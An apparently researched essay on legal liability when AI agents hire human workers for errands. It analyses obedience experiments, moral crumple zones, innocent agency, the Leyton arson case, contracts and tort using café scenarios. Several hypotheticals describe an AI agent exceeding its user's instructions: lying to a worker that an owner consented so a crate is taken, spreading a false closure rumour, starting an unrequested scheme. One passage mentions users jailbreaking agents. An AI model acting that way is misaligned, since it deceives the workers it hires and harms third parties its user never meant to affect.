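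An earlier series of four online experiments, with 1,701 participants, found somewhat more resistance to an AI. In the first, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company that was cutting salaries. Each proposed a cut for an employee named Jamie Williams. A supervisor then told them to make it $4,151, saying that Williams was a single parent and would probably miss more work. The supervisor was an AI program called CompNet for some participants and a human specialist for the others.

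On average, participants moved their figure about 24% of the way toward the AI supervisor's number and 31% of the way toward the human's. The difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It appeared again in the fourth experiment, where 320 people recommended a bonus for someone they believed to be a real partner. The supervisor told them to give only 8 cents because the partner was a single parent. They moved 29% of the way toward this figure when the supervisor was an AI and 40% when it was a human. The researchers had made up the partner's profile, so nobody lost any money.

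The second and third experiments tested possible reasons for this. Giving the AI supervisor a human-sounding voice and describing it as able to feel emotions made no difference to obedience, but describing the human supervisor as poor at empathy and planning lowered it. Participants moved 26% of the way toward that supervisor's figure, about the same as for an AI, compared with 42% for a human supervisor described as strong in both. They may have been resisting any boss, human or AI, who didn't seem to understand the employee's situation.

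A later study, *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), found no such difference for a harmless rule. 977 Americans saw a screen with 20 coins worth ten cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could stop this at any time and keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus. Waiting cost them $1.20, and breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

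Roughly half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 64.3% of them followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who learned that another person had chosen it. The sample was large enough for Suri and colleagues to rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that many people will follow a pointless instruction from an AI, such as walking in circles outside Porto's city hall, but weaker evidence about whether they would follow one that would hurt someone.

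Two Polish studies put a physical robot in charge. In a 2025 experiment at SWPS University, participants had the tedious job of changing file extensions, and either a person or a humanoid robot named Pepper urged them on when they paused. The university reports obedience of 75% with the person and 63% with the robot. Participants changed an average of 355 files for the person and 224 for the robot. Again, the task harmed nobody, so those who stopped working for the robot may have been bored.

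The other study, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), used a task that seemed to cause pain. It adapted Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an authority figure tells participants to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. The shocks are fake, and according to Science in Poland, researchers may now use only ten buttons, up to a supposed 150 volts. Obedience was very high whether a robot or a human professor gave the instructions, with no clear difference between the two.

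But Grzyb and colleagues tested only 20 people with each authority figure. If 18 had obeyed the professor and 12 the robot, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would still have given a p-value of about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study could therefore have missed a sizeable difference.

The experiments suggest that people are sometimes a little more reluctant to obey a machine than a person, but not enough for a marketplace to rely on that reluctance. Participants also knew whether a person or a machine was giving the orders. Someone hired through RentAHuman may not know, and so may not be more cautious.

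The larger difference is that participants in the salary and shock experiments could see what was wrong with their instructions, whereas a worker asked to photograph a café door sees nothing to object to. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Köbis and colleagues, mentions a similar case in which ride-sharing software prompted drivers to move elsewhere to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. Drivers could have followed the prompt without knowing its purpose.

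### The moral crumple zone

If an errand causes harm, the worker is often the first person the victim can identify. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame an accident on the nearest human operator of an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

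One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

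In a more recent example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Within about a week, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a video, so some of the blame was probably fair. But Elish questions whether anyone could do the job properly, since people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours and then taking over in an instant.

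A hired worker resembles these operators in some ways. In variant (b) of the café case, the worker who counted customers was at the scene and may have sent proof of identity, while the user was never there. The worker did not choose the plan and could not see the rest of it. If the owner discovered the harassment and the police found only this worker, people might well assume the worker was the harasser, or at least a willing helper.

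The comparison fails in other ways. A pilot or a safety driver has a duty to supervise the machine, and US aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft even when the autopilot is flying. A worker at the café has no such duty and can't stop the AI agent from hiring someone else. But the worker has much more control over their own part than the operators at Three Mile Island had over the reactor. Nobody was rushing the worker through an emergency, and they could have turned the job down.

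It can therefore be fair to blame a worker for their own act but not for the whole plan. In variant (c), a worker who tells customers the café is closing, with no reason to believe it, deserves some blame for spreading the rumour. The photographer in variant (b) did nothing wrong by taking a picture of a door, and calling them a harasser would be the kind of mistake Elish describes.

Elish also gives an example in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians' only sign of a problem was patients' complaints of pain. The accidents became public about two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish argues that moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a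 highly publicized accident, before anyone has worked out what happened.

A café worker knows as little as those technicians did, but the timing could be much worse. The café's owner might post the worker's picture online the same afternoon, while the police could need weeks to get records from the marketplace and the payment company. Until then, a saved copy of the listing and messages would help the worker by at least showing what the requester had asked for.

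The user can end up in the crumple zone too. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal. Elish treats this as a case where the human keeps all the responsibility while the car does more of the driving. OpenTrain's confirmation step could have a similar effect on a user who approves dozens of hires a day. Unlike the worker, however, the user can ask the AI agent for the whole plan before approving any of it.

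## Who is criminally liable along the chain

To convict a user or a worker over an errand that went wrong, a court needs proof of a particular offence. Most offences have two parts. The guilty act (*actus reus*) is the conduct the law forbids, along with any required result, such as a death. The guilty mind (*mens rea*) is the mental state that makes this conduct a crime. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella home has done the physical part of theft, but isn't a thief if they honestly thought it was their own.

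### Four degrees of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that many US states have partly adopted, distinguishes four kinds of guilty mind. A person acts purposely if they want to bring about a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that their actions will cause it. A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, while a negligent person isn't aware of the risk but should be. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a sensible person would behave. If an offence doesn't specify a kind of guilty mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so ordinary carelessness is not usually a crime.

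Under criminal law, an AI agent can neither act nor have a guilty mind. The Code defines an act as "a bodily movement", which software cannot make, and the law does not treat software as having a mind. A court therefore has to look at what the people in the task chain did. The user typed an instruction, the developer released a product and the worker ran an errand. Each of these is an act, so the court must decide whether any of these people acted with a guilty mind.

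### Crimes committed through innocent people

A person can commit a crime by using someone else to carry it out unknowingly. Lawyers call the unknowing person an innocent agent, because they carry out the act without the guilty mind the crime requires, on behalf of someone who has it.

In the English case R v Michael (1840), Catherine Michael wanted to kill her infant son. She gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, a poisonous opium mixture, and told the nurse to give him a teaspoonful every night as medicine. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, mistitled *People v. Acosta*, the nurse decided he didn't need it. Legum's *R. v. Michael* adds that another child found the bottle on the mantelpiece and gave some to the baby, who died. The court treated the mother as if she had administered the poison herself.

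She had not chosen the child who gave the poison, and the person she did choose had ignored her instructions. By the same reasoning, a user who wants a crime to happen can't escape liability just because an AI agent picked the worker.

*Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a request that could easily appear as a marketplace listing. Someone asks another person to collect an item from a house and falsely says that the owner has agreed. The collector who fetches the item does the physical part of burglary but commits no crime, because they believe the owner has consented. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the person who lied is guilty of the burglary.

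Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code contains a similar rule, which *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, a chapter of a legal treatise, calls liability through an "innocent instrumentality". Pennsylvania has enacted the rule in *Liability for conduct of another; complicity*. It applies to anyone who has the guilty mind an offence requires and "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in" the conduct that makes up the offence.

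When an AI agent hires the worker, both the AI agent and the worker may lack a guilty mind. The AI agent can't legally be an innocent agent, because the Code's definition of a person covers only human beings and, where relevant, corporations. A court would probably treat the AI agent as a tool, like the bottle in R v Michael, and the worker as the innocent agent. The user would then be liable if they had the guilty mind. If the user meant no harm either, nobody would be liable under the doctrine of innocent agency.

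It also protects only workers who really don't know. Krook cites a 1950 English judgment which held that an accomplice must "at least know the essential matters" of the offence. But a person can't avoid knowledge by refusing to look, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Under the *Model Penal Code*, someone knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is not. By that test, a worker who thinks "this is almost certainly a scam, so I'd better not ask" knows, but one who never considers the possibility does not, even if most people would have been suspicious.

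### Five scenarios and twenty outcomes

Krook applied these ideas to five scenarios. In the first, the AI agent starts the pyramid scheme that its user never asked for. In the second, a user plans a bank robbery and jailbreaks the AI agent, tricking it into ignoring its safety rules. In the third, nobody can identify the user, perhaps because they used a shell company or a model that requires no account. In the fourth, a group of users give instructions with no one in charge. In the fifth, AI agents direct other AI agents in separate branches, like the cells of a terrorist organization.

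Krook assesses whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker are criminally liable in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The user who plans the robbery is the only party Krook finds clearly liable. In ten outcomes, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine the party is not liable. Krook concludes that the law needs reform.

Krook's totals are consistent with his separate findings if two developers he calls "unlikely" to be liable count as conditional and one he calls "very unlikely" counts among the nine outcomes with no liability. The bigger problem is that five of those nine are the AI agent itself, counted once in each scenario. No court can convict software, and Krook argues against changing that, so these five outcomes don't show whether a crime goes unpunished. Excluding them leaves 15 outcomes, of which one is clear, ten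 are conditional and four have no liability.

Even those four may not matter, because a crime needs only one guilty person. The law has not failed if the bank robber goes to prison and the person who innocently rented out the van does not. It is more useful to count the scenarios in which no one is guilty.

| Scenario | Who can be guilty | When nobody is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent exceeds a lawful instruction | A worker who knows about the crime | The worker doesn't know |
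| User plans a crime | The user, in every case; a worker who knows; possibly the developer | Never |
| Nobody can identify the user | The user, if they intended the crime; a worker who knows | The user intended no crime and the worker doesn't know |
| Group of users | Any user who intended the crime; a worker who knows | No user intended it and the worker doesn't know |
| AI agents direct other AI agents | A user who intended the crime; a worker who knows | The user intended no crime and the worker doesn't know |

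Someone could be guilty in every scenario, but in four of them it is possible that nobody is. In all four, the reason would be that no user intended the crime and the worker didn't know about it. Krook has therefore found one responsibility gap that can appear in several settings. In the scenario with the unidentified user, Krook lists the user as not liable but describes them as someone who prompts the AI agent to commit a crime. Such a user is guilty but the police can't find them, so this is an accountability gap rather than a responsibility gap.

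The figure of 1 in 20 also depends on which scenarios Krook chose to include, so it is not an estimate of how often crimes would go unpunished. Adding three more criminal users would have raised the count from one to four.

### Three corrections to the law

Some of the law behind these scenarios is out of date. Krook considers a user who plans one crime and gets a worse one of the same kind. He writes that the user's liability depends on whether they foresaw the worse crime as possible, citing the 1985 case Chan Wing-siu. The UK Supreme Court (2016) rejected that rule as an error in R v Jogee. Foresight is now only evidence, though sometimes strong evidence, that someone intended to assist or encourage the crime.

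Suppose a user has an AI agent recruit a willing burglar and realizes that the burglar might stab somebody. If the burglar kills the householder, the old rule could have made the user guilty of murder simply for foreseeing that risk. To convict the user of murder today, a jury would have to infer from all the evidence that the user intended to help or encourage a murder, though a manslaughter conviction might still be possible. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* describes the judgment that changed the rule as a "huge sea change" for prosecutors. The judgment makes users harder to convict than Krook's account implies.

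The second correction concerns Cogan and Leak, a 1970s case that Krook uses to show how a mistaken belief protects an innocent agent. Leak arranged for his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. A jury convicted Cogan of rape and an appeal court later overturned the conviction, according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, but Krook writes that prosecutors did not charge him. Leak's conviction stood because he had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose", in the words of the judgment quoted in *Regina v Cogan and Another*.

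A hired worker is much better off never being charged than being convicted and winning an appeal. Leak's case is also weaker authority than it seems. The Law Commission notes that some commentators think certain crimes must be committed in person, and quotes one who called it a "violent wrench of the English language" to say that Leak had committed the rape himself.

Finally, Krook argues that if the user abandons the robbery, workers who helped to prepare it are immune unless they encouraged the user. His source is a 2006 Law Commission report, which described this as a weakness in the law and recommended changing it. Parliament did so in the Serious Crime Act 2007. It is now an offence in England to assist a crime that one intends or believes will happen, even if it never does, so a worker who rents a van knowing that it is for a robbery can be guilty.

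### The café in a criminal court

A good way to begin analyzing any of the café variants is to imagine that one person did everything, with full knowledge. If that person would have committed no crime, the AI agent's involvement does not create a gap in the criminal law.

In variant (b), where the user secretly wants to harass the owner, the five visits alone may not be a crime. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions that amounts to harassment, and an owner who never notices the visits has probably not been harassed yet. Once the user exploits the information, for example by repeatedly turning up to frighten the owner during the quiet hour, the user has committed the offence. The Act also attributes conduct to the person who procured it, so the workers' visits could count against the user too.

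In variant (b), the user is guilty, but the workers are not, because they neither knew nor had reason to know what the visits were for. A prosecutor may still lose the case against the user for lack of proof if the AI agent's log contains only an innocent-sounding question about whether the café will close. One threatening message from the user could provide that proof.

In variant (c), the AI agent pays a worker to spread a false rumour about a business. This is not generally a crime in England, which abolished criminal libel in 2010. It can be fraud if someone lies dishonestly to gain money or property, so the version where the baker wants the café's lease is closer to an offence. But the ordinary worried baker would probably commit no crime even by starting the rumour deliberately. The café's main remedy is a claim for compensation, which depends on different rules.

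A small change to variant (c) produces a gap in criminal liability. Suppose the AI agent tries to find out what the café is still buying by paying a worker to take a crate from the back step, photograph the invoice and throw the rest away. It falsely tells the worker that the owner has agreed. A person who did this knowingly would be guilty of theft. But the worker believes the owner has consented, and the baker only asked whether the café would close, so neither is guilty, and a perfect log of every message would prove it.

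The baker might be reckless, however, if the same AI agent had sent a worker to take another shop's delivery a month earlier, and the baker had read the report and then given the agent the same open-ended instruction. Recklessness is not enough for theft, which requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently, but it can be enough for criminal damage, which in England includes destroying property while aware of an unreasonable risk of doing so.

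It is less certain that a reckless person can commit a crime through an innocent agent. Section 2.06, as worded, requires only the guilty mind that the offence itself requires, which could be recklessness. The Law Commission's proposed statute for England would have required an intention to cause the physical part of the crime. A reckless person might therefore be guilty in Pennsylvania but not in England.

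A baker who never thought about the risk, but should have, is at most negligent, which is rarely enough for a property crime. It can be enough if someone dies. If the AI agent sent a worker onto a rotten roof to photograph the café's deliveries and the worker fell and died, a court could consider whether the baker had shown "such disregard for the life and safety of others" as to be criminal, a test from a 1925 case that Krook cites. Krook doubts that users can foresee much of what AI agents do, but expects the defence that they could not have foreseen the harm to weaken as the agents' failures become common knowledge. After incidents such as the invented murder tip in Philadelphia, a user can hardly claim that nobody knew an AI agent might make things up.

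Wilful blindness is easier for a prosecutor to use against the worker than against the user, because it concerns facts that already exist. A baker who sees the message "the owner is shouting at the worker about the crate" and switches off notifications is avoiding such a fact, but one who vaguely worries about what the software might do next week is not. The worker is at the back step, and if the listing asks them to come before dawn and avoid the staff, they may well realize that the owner probably hasn't agreed. A worker who takes the crate anyway could be guilty of theft without knowing anything about the baker's question or the AI agent.

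If the baker's company ran the AI agent, a prosecutor might charge the company. English courts have traditionally looked for a guilty mind among the few senior people who represent the company's "controlling mind and will", as Krook explains. Parliament widened this in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, so that a company is also guilty if a senior manager commits one while acting within their authority. US federal law goes further and can hold a company criminally responsible for an ordinary employee's offence, if the employee was doing their job and meant partly to benefit the company. All of these rules attribute a human being's guilty mind to the company, so if the AI agent alone came up with the theft, there is no guilty mind to attribute.

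### When human organizers hired strangers

There is no available precedent for prosecuting an AI agent's user over a crime that a hired worker carried out unknowingly. But people were hiring strangers to commit crimes long before AI agents existed, and those cases show what happens to the people at the scene and how far up the chain the police get.

The best-known example is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in February 2017. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, smeared a nerve agent on his face. Both said the men who hired them had described it as a prank for a video show. If so, they were innocent agents. Malaysia nevertheless charged them with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence, and in 2018 the trial judge ruled that the evidence was strong enough to require a defence.

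No court decided whether the women had known. Prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah in March 2019. Huong pleaded guilty the next month to the lesser offence of causing hurt by dangerous means and was released in May. Malaysian police had named four North Korean suspects, but the organizers had left the country on the day of the killing and remained out of reach, so they have never stood trial. The two women spent more than two years in custody, which suggests that innocent agency offers weak protection in practice.

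The fire at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, on March 20, 2024, involved a longer chain, described in the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025). The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, wanted to damage businesses that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. A Telegram account called Privet Bot dealt with Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer. Earl passed the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. At the time of the fire, only Earl among these men knew why anyone wanted the warehouse burned.

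Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty. The jury convicted Mensah, Rose and Asmena of aggravated arson, for being reckless about whether they endangered life, and acquitted the driver of knowing involvement. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* gives the prison terms: 17 years for Earl, 12 for Reeves and between seven and nine for the three men who went to set the fire. The jury also convicted a sixth man, Ashton Evans, who learned of the offending and did not report it.

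The evidence included security and traffic camera footage tracking the car, phone records connecting the men, and DNA on a dropped knife that matched Rose's. Mensah had also livestreamed the fire to Earl as proof of the work, and the police recovered the video. Requesters on RentAHuman often demand photographs or videos for the same reason, so an organizer who insists on proof may be creating evidence of the crime.

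Linking this fire to another also mattered. Inside Croydon's *Croydon men in Russian ‘spy ring’ sentenced to 40 years in jail* (2025) reports that local officers began the investigation, and the police's Counter Terrorism Command took over after learning that someone had set fire to another of the company's warehouses, in Madrid. The police arrested Earl three weeks after the Leyton fire, before they had arrested any of the three men who went to set it. But whoever was behind Privet Bot was not caught, and the judge remarked that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

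In sentencing, the judge also treated the terrorist purpose as making the arson somewhat worse for all the men, but reduced its effect for those who hadn't known about it. The defence had argued that men who knew nothing of the plot's purpose should not receive longer sentences because of it. The judge disagreed and compared them to a burglar who steals a locked case for a client without asking what is inside. If the case turns out to hold vital medicine, the burglary is more serious, even though the burglar didn't know.

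This reasoning applies only to workers who know that the errand itself is a crime. Someone who agrees to burn down a building accepts the risk that the client's hidden purpose makes the crime more serious. The same reasoning does not cover a worker who agrees to photograph a café door, because that errand is not a crime that a hidden purpose could aggravate. Whether a worker knew about the crime can decide the verdict. The driver had taken the arsonists to the warehouse, but he was acquitted because the jury was not sure that he had known what they were going to do.

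In a third case, the police did not catch the organizer. Over several nights in May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych, a Ukrainian living in London, set fire to a car and two homes linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. ABC News' *Man who set fire to homes linked to PM jailed* (2026) reports that a Russian speaker called El Money recruited him online. El Money first paid him to put up anti-Islam posters, then offered larger sums for the fires and sent instructions for mixing the fuel. Lavrynovych said El Money also threatened him.

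In June 2026, a jury unanimously convicted Lavrynovych and an accomplice, Stanislav Carpiuc, of conspiracy to commit arson, according to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026). AP's *2 men sentenced to prison for arson on property* (2026) reports that Lavrynovych was sentenced to seven years and Carpiuc to two. The case against Carpiuc was that he supported and encouraged Lavrynovych, including by helping with a cryptocurrency payment, according to 2 Hare Court (2026), the chambers of one of the prosecuting barristers. Nobody has publicly identified El Money. Prosecutors did not use the National Security Act, so the jury heard no evidence of a link to Moscow, but a retired police commander who had overseen the early investigation said the plot fitted the pattern of Russian sabotage.

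In each of these cases, the organizers intended a crime that existing law covered, but they escaped because they were abroad or anonymous. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) warns that increasingly autonomous AI agents will make it harder to assign blame to a human user, owner or programmer. The sabotage cases suggest that organizers can often escape without such agents, by using a messaging account from another country. These cases may even overstate how successful the police are, because someone stood trial in each of them. ABC News reports at least 192 attacks in a wider Russian campaign across Europe since 2022.

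AI agents could still make matters worse by replacing middlemen like Earl, who received the longest sentence. He took a vague commission from people abroad, found others to carry it out and checked their work, all of which an AI agent could do. With an AI agent in his place, the police might have recovered a more complete record of the plot, but the most culpable person within their reach would have been Reeves or Mensah.

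### Proposals for reform

Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge, so that they would be guilty of causing a harm regardless of what they intended or foresaw. He compares a user who lets an AI agent loose to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who in England is liable for the damage it does after escaping. This would settle the case of the crate, because the baker's innocent state of mind would no longer matter.

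The animal rule, however, governs compensation, whereas a criminal conviction is a public judgement that someone did wrong. The *Model Penal Code* mostly limits strict liability to minor violations and to other statutes that plainly call for it. Restricting the animal rule to commonly known risks would make it fairer but would again raise the question of what the user should have foreseen. Krook concedes that an AI agent may never have behaved dangerously before, in which case its user would probably escape liability.

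He also suggests making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI model's safety rules. Prosecutors could then bring charges before a robbery takes place. The law could also criminalize researchers who break those rules to find weaknesses, unless it exempted them. It would not cover the harasser in variant (b), who can request a photograph of a café door without bypassing any safety rules.

Krook favours strict liability for developers where AI agents threaten public safety or whole economies, as with chemical companies whose products get into rivers. He would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian corporate law does. A company that released an AI agent with almost no testing could then be reckless even if no single employee was. The strongest objection to strict liability is that a chemical company can usually prevent leaks, while developers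 have tried for years to stop jailbreaks without success, so a developer could be convicted after taking every known precaution. Judging the company by its systems avoids this, but would give the café little help, since a careful developer's AI agent can still arrange the theft of one crate.

According to Krook, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed a more direct duty, which would require developers to build AI agents that follow the law as human employees must. Such an agent would refuse to lie to a worker about the crate, but it would still arrange the five errands in variant (b) because the user has hidden what the errands are for.

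Another option is to require a person to approve important decisions. If the baker had to confirm the crate errand before the AI agent could post it, the baker would either stop the theft or knowingly take part in it, which would supply the guilty mind. Krook objects that AI agents make too many decisions for people to check, and that people often can't tell in advance which ones are critical. A user who approves a hundred errands without reading them is careless, which is usually not a crime.

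Krook expects that courts may in time impose a duty of care on workers to take reasonable steps to ensure that an AI agent's orders are lawful. In his example, an AI agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money. The duty seems reasonable for a request that suspicious, though wilful blindness may already cover it. But a worker asked to photograph a door could not discover the purpose through any reasonable amount of checking. Krook also warns that when the user is anonymous, the police will have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible as the only person they can identify. A broad duty would make that easier without penalizing the users it was supposed to deter.

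In a 2024 article on what they call "hard AI crime", Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor accept that sometimes no human deserves punishment for what an AI agent did. They propose "a new punitive regime, separate from criminal law", to deter the AI agent itself. Drawing on economics, they argue that software that weighs gains against losses could treat a penalty as a loss, even though it can't feel guilt or fear prison.

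Krook doubts there is anything to punish. A user can get around a penalty on one conversation by opening another, and a penalty on the whole model affects everyone who uses it lawfully. A more basic difficulty is that a penalty can deter an AI agent only if its developer has made it responsive to penalties, and a developer who could do that reliably might instead train it not to commit the crime. Nerantzi and Sartor's proposal is meant for cases where such training has failed, but the same failure could leave the AI agent unresponsive to the penalty.

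## Who owes compensation, wages and safe work

Even when nobody has committed a crime, someone may owe the worker $5 or the café's owner a month's lost income. Civil courts decide such claims. A claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can often win without proving that anyone meant harm. The worker's claim for pay depends on a contract, and an AI agent can't be a party to one because it is not a legal person.

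### Who hired the worker

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, a person can form a contract by dealing with such a program if they know, or have reason to know, that their action will complete the deal. The program is a tool, and the contract is with whoever uses it. Despite the name, it isn't an agent in the legal sense, because only a person can be one. A worker who takes the $5 job of photographing the café door therefore has a contract with the baker.

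The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to copy, gave a similar answer in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, for example by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) describes this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and says a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person doesn't have to know what the system is doing. If the baker had used a vendor's ready-made connection to RentAHuman, these factors would still point to the baker rather than the vendor.

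The rule describes the kind of person a court should look for but doesn't identify that person, so an unpaid worker may have a contract with someone they can never find.

### When the AI agent exceeds its instructions

A human assistant who exceeds their instructions can still bind their employer if the employer's own conduct made the assistant appear to have authority. Similarly, under article 7 of the model law, a person who uses software can't disown its action merely because the action was unexpected. Countries can adopt an optional exception, article 8, which lets the user disown the action if they could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

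Suppose the AI agent misplaces a decimal point and offers $5,000 for the photograph of the door. The baker could not have expected this, and most workers would realize that something had gone wrong, so article 8 would probably protect the baker. In variant (c), where the AI agent hires a worker for $10 to tell customers that the café is closing, the baker may be just as surprised, but the worker has no reason to think that the requester doesn't know about the listing. The baker would therefore owe the $10 unless the worker knew that the rumour was false, since courts generally refuse to enforce a contract to commit a wrong.

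*Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. The baker's question about the café didn't mention hiring anybody, but the baker had put money into a marketplace account for the AI agent to use, which is good evidence that the baker was willing to pay for errands. Scholz's argument would be more persuasive if the AI agent had found a saved payment card and opened the account on its own.

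The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries in December 2024, but UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of conventions and model laws, updated on September 1, does not list it and so records no enactments. Businesses can meanwhile settle the question in their own contracts, though someone who takes a $5 errand is unlikely to negotiate terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for such business contracts, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

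### The café's claim

The café's owner has no contract with anyone in the task chain and has to rely on tort law, the rules under which people must compensate those they wrong. Three kinds of tort liability matter most here:

- **Negligence** makes people pay for foreseeable harm that they carelessly cause to someone to whom they owed a duty of care.
- **Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It normally doesn't extend to independent contractors, so a homeowner who hires a self-employed plumber doesn't pay for the plumber's careless driving. The homeowner can still be liable for ordering a harmful act or for carelessly choosing an incompetent plumber.
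- **Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective product, usually without proof of carelessness.

Ratcliffe v Evans (1892) is a precedent for claims over false rumours that a business is closing. A newspaper wrongly reported that an engineer had gone out of business, and the English Court of Appeal let him keep £120 in damages for a general fall in trade, although he couldn't name the customers he had lost. To succeed in this tort, called malicious falsehood, the claimant must show malice, which usually means that the defendant knew the statement was false, didn't care whether it was true, or had some other improper motive.

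In variant (c), a worker acted without malice if they honestly believed the listing, but could be liable if they suspected that the rumour was invented and repeated it anyway. If the worker said that the café was closing because it couldn't pay its debts, the owner might sue for defamation instead, and in England honest belief is generally no defence to that. A worker paid $10 for the errand could then lose thousands.

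The baker didn't know about the rumour, so the baker wasn't malicious either. If a human employee of the bakery had made up the rumour to help with the job, the café could probably have sued the bakery, because vicarious liability would have made it responsible for the employee's malice. An AI agent can't commit a tort, so the baker can't be vicariously liable for one. By using software instead of an assistant, the baker has unintentionally removed the café's best route to compensation.

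The owner could still argue that the baker was negligent in giving software a payment card and an open-ended goal without requiring approval for each hire. But courts rarely award negligence damages for pure economic loss, where the claimant has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. The rumour drove away the café's customers but damaged no property, so the café might recover nothing even if the baker was careless and the harm was foreseeable.

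The same obstacle protects the developer, who was also further from the events. The café may therefore be unable to sue anyone successfully, even with a complete log. But if the baker learns about the rumour, for example by reading the AI agent's report, and lets the errand continue, the baker is no longer innocent. A café owner who has traced the rumour to the baker should therefore write to the baker immediately.

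For other errands, civil law can impose liability where criminal law does not. When the AI agent falsely told a worker that the owner had agreed to have a crate removed, neither the worker nor the baker was guilty of theft. But taking someone else's goods is also a tort called conversion, even if the taker honestly believed they had permission. The café can recover the crate's value from the worker, who can generally claim it back from whoever misled them, if the worker can find that person.

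### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lawmakers passed the rule as Assembly Bill 316, with a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation as a supporter, and the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried to use this defence, and describes the ban as narrow.

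The ban removes a defence without creating a new claim, so the café would still have to prove a tort. The statute also allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The baker could not argue that the AI agent acted on its own, but could argue that no sensible baker would expect a question about a café to produce a rumour. These arguments are similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish the forbidden one from the permitted one.

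The defendants, the baker and the developer, can both argue that the hired worker is to blame for spreading the rumour without checking it, and the statute expressly preserves such arguments. The moral crumple zone that Elish described could take a legal form in this way. If the worker can't pay their share of the damages, the café may not be fully compensated.

### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's own servers. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and they must presume a defect if the developer refuses. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively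 difficult and the claimant shows a defect is likely.

When a hired worker helps cause the harm, the directive takes the opposite approach from California. Under article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Suppose a defective AI agent tells a worker to clean a café's floor with two chemicals that produce a toxic gas, and a customer breathes it in. The developer would owe the customer full compensation even if the worker should have read the labels. It could later try to recover part of the money from the worker.

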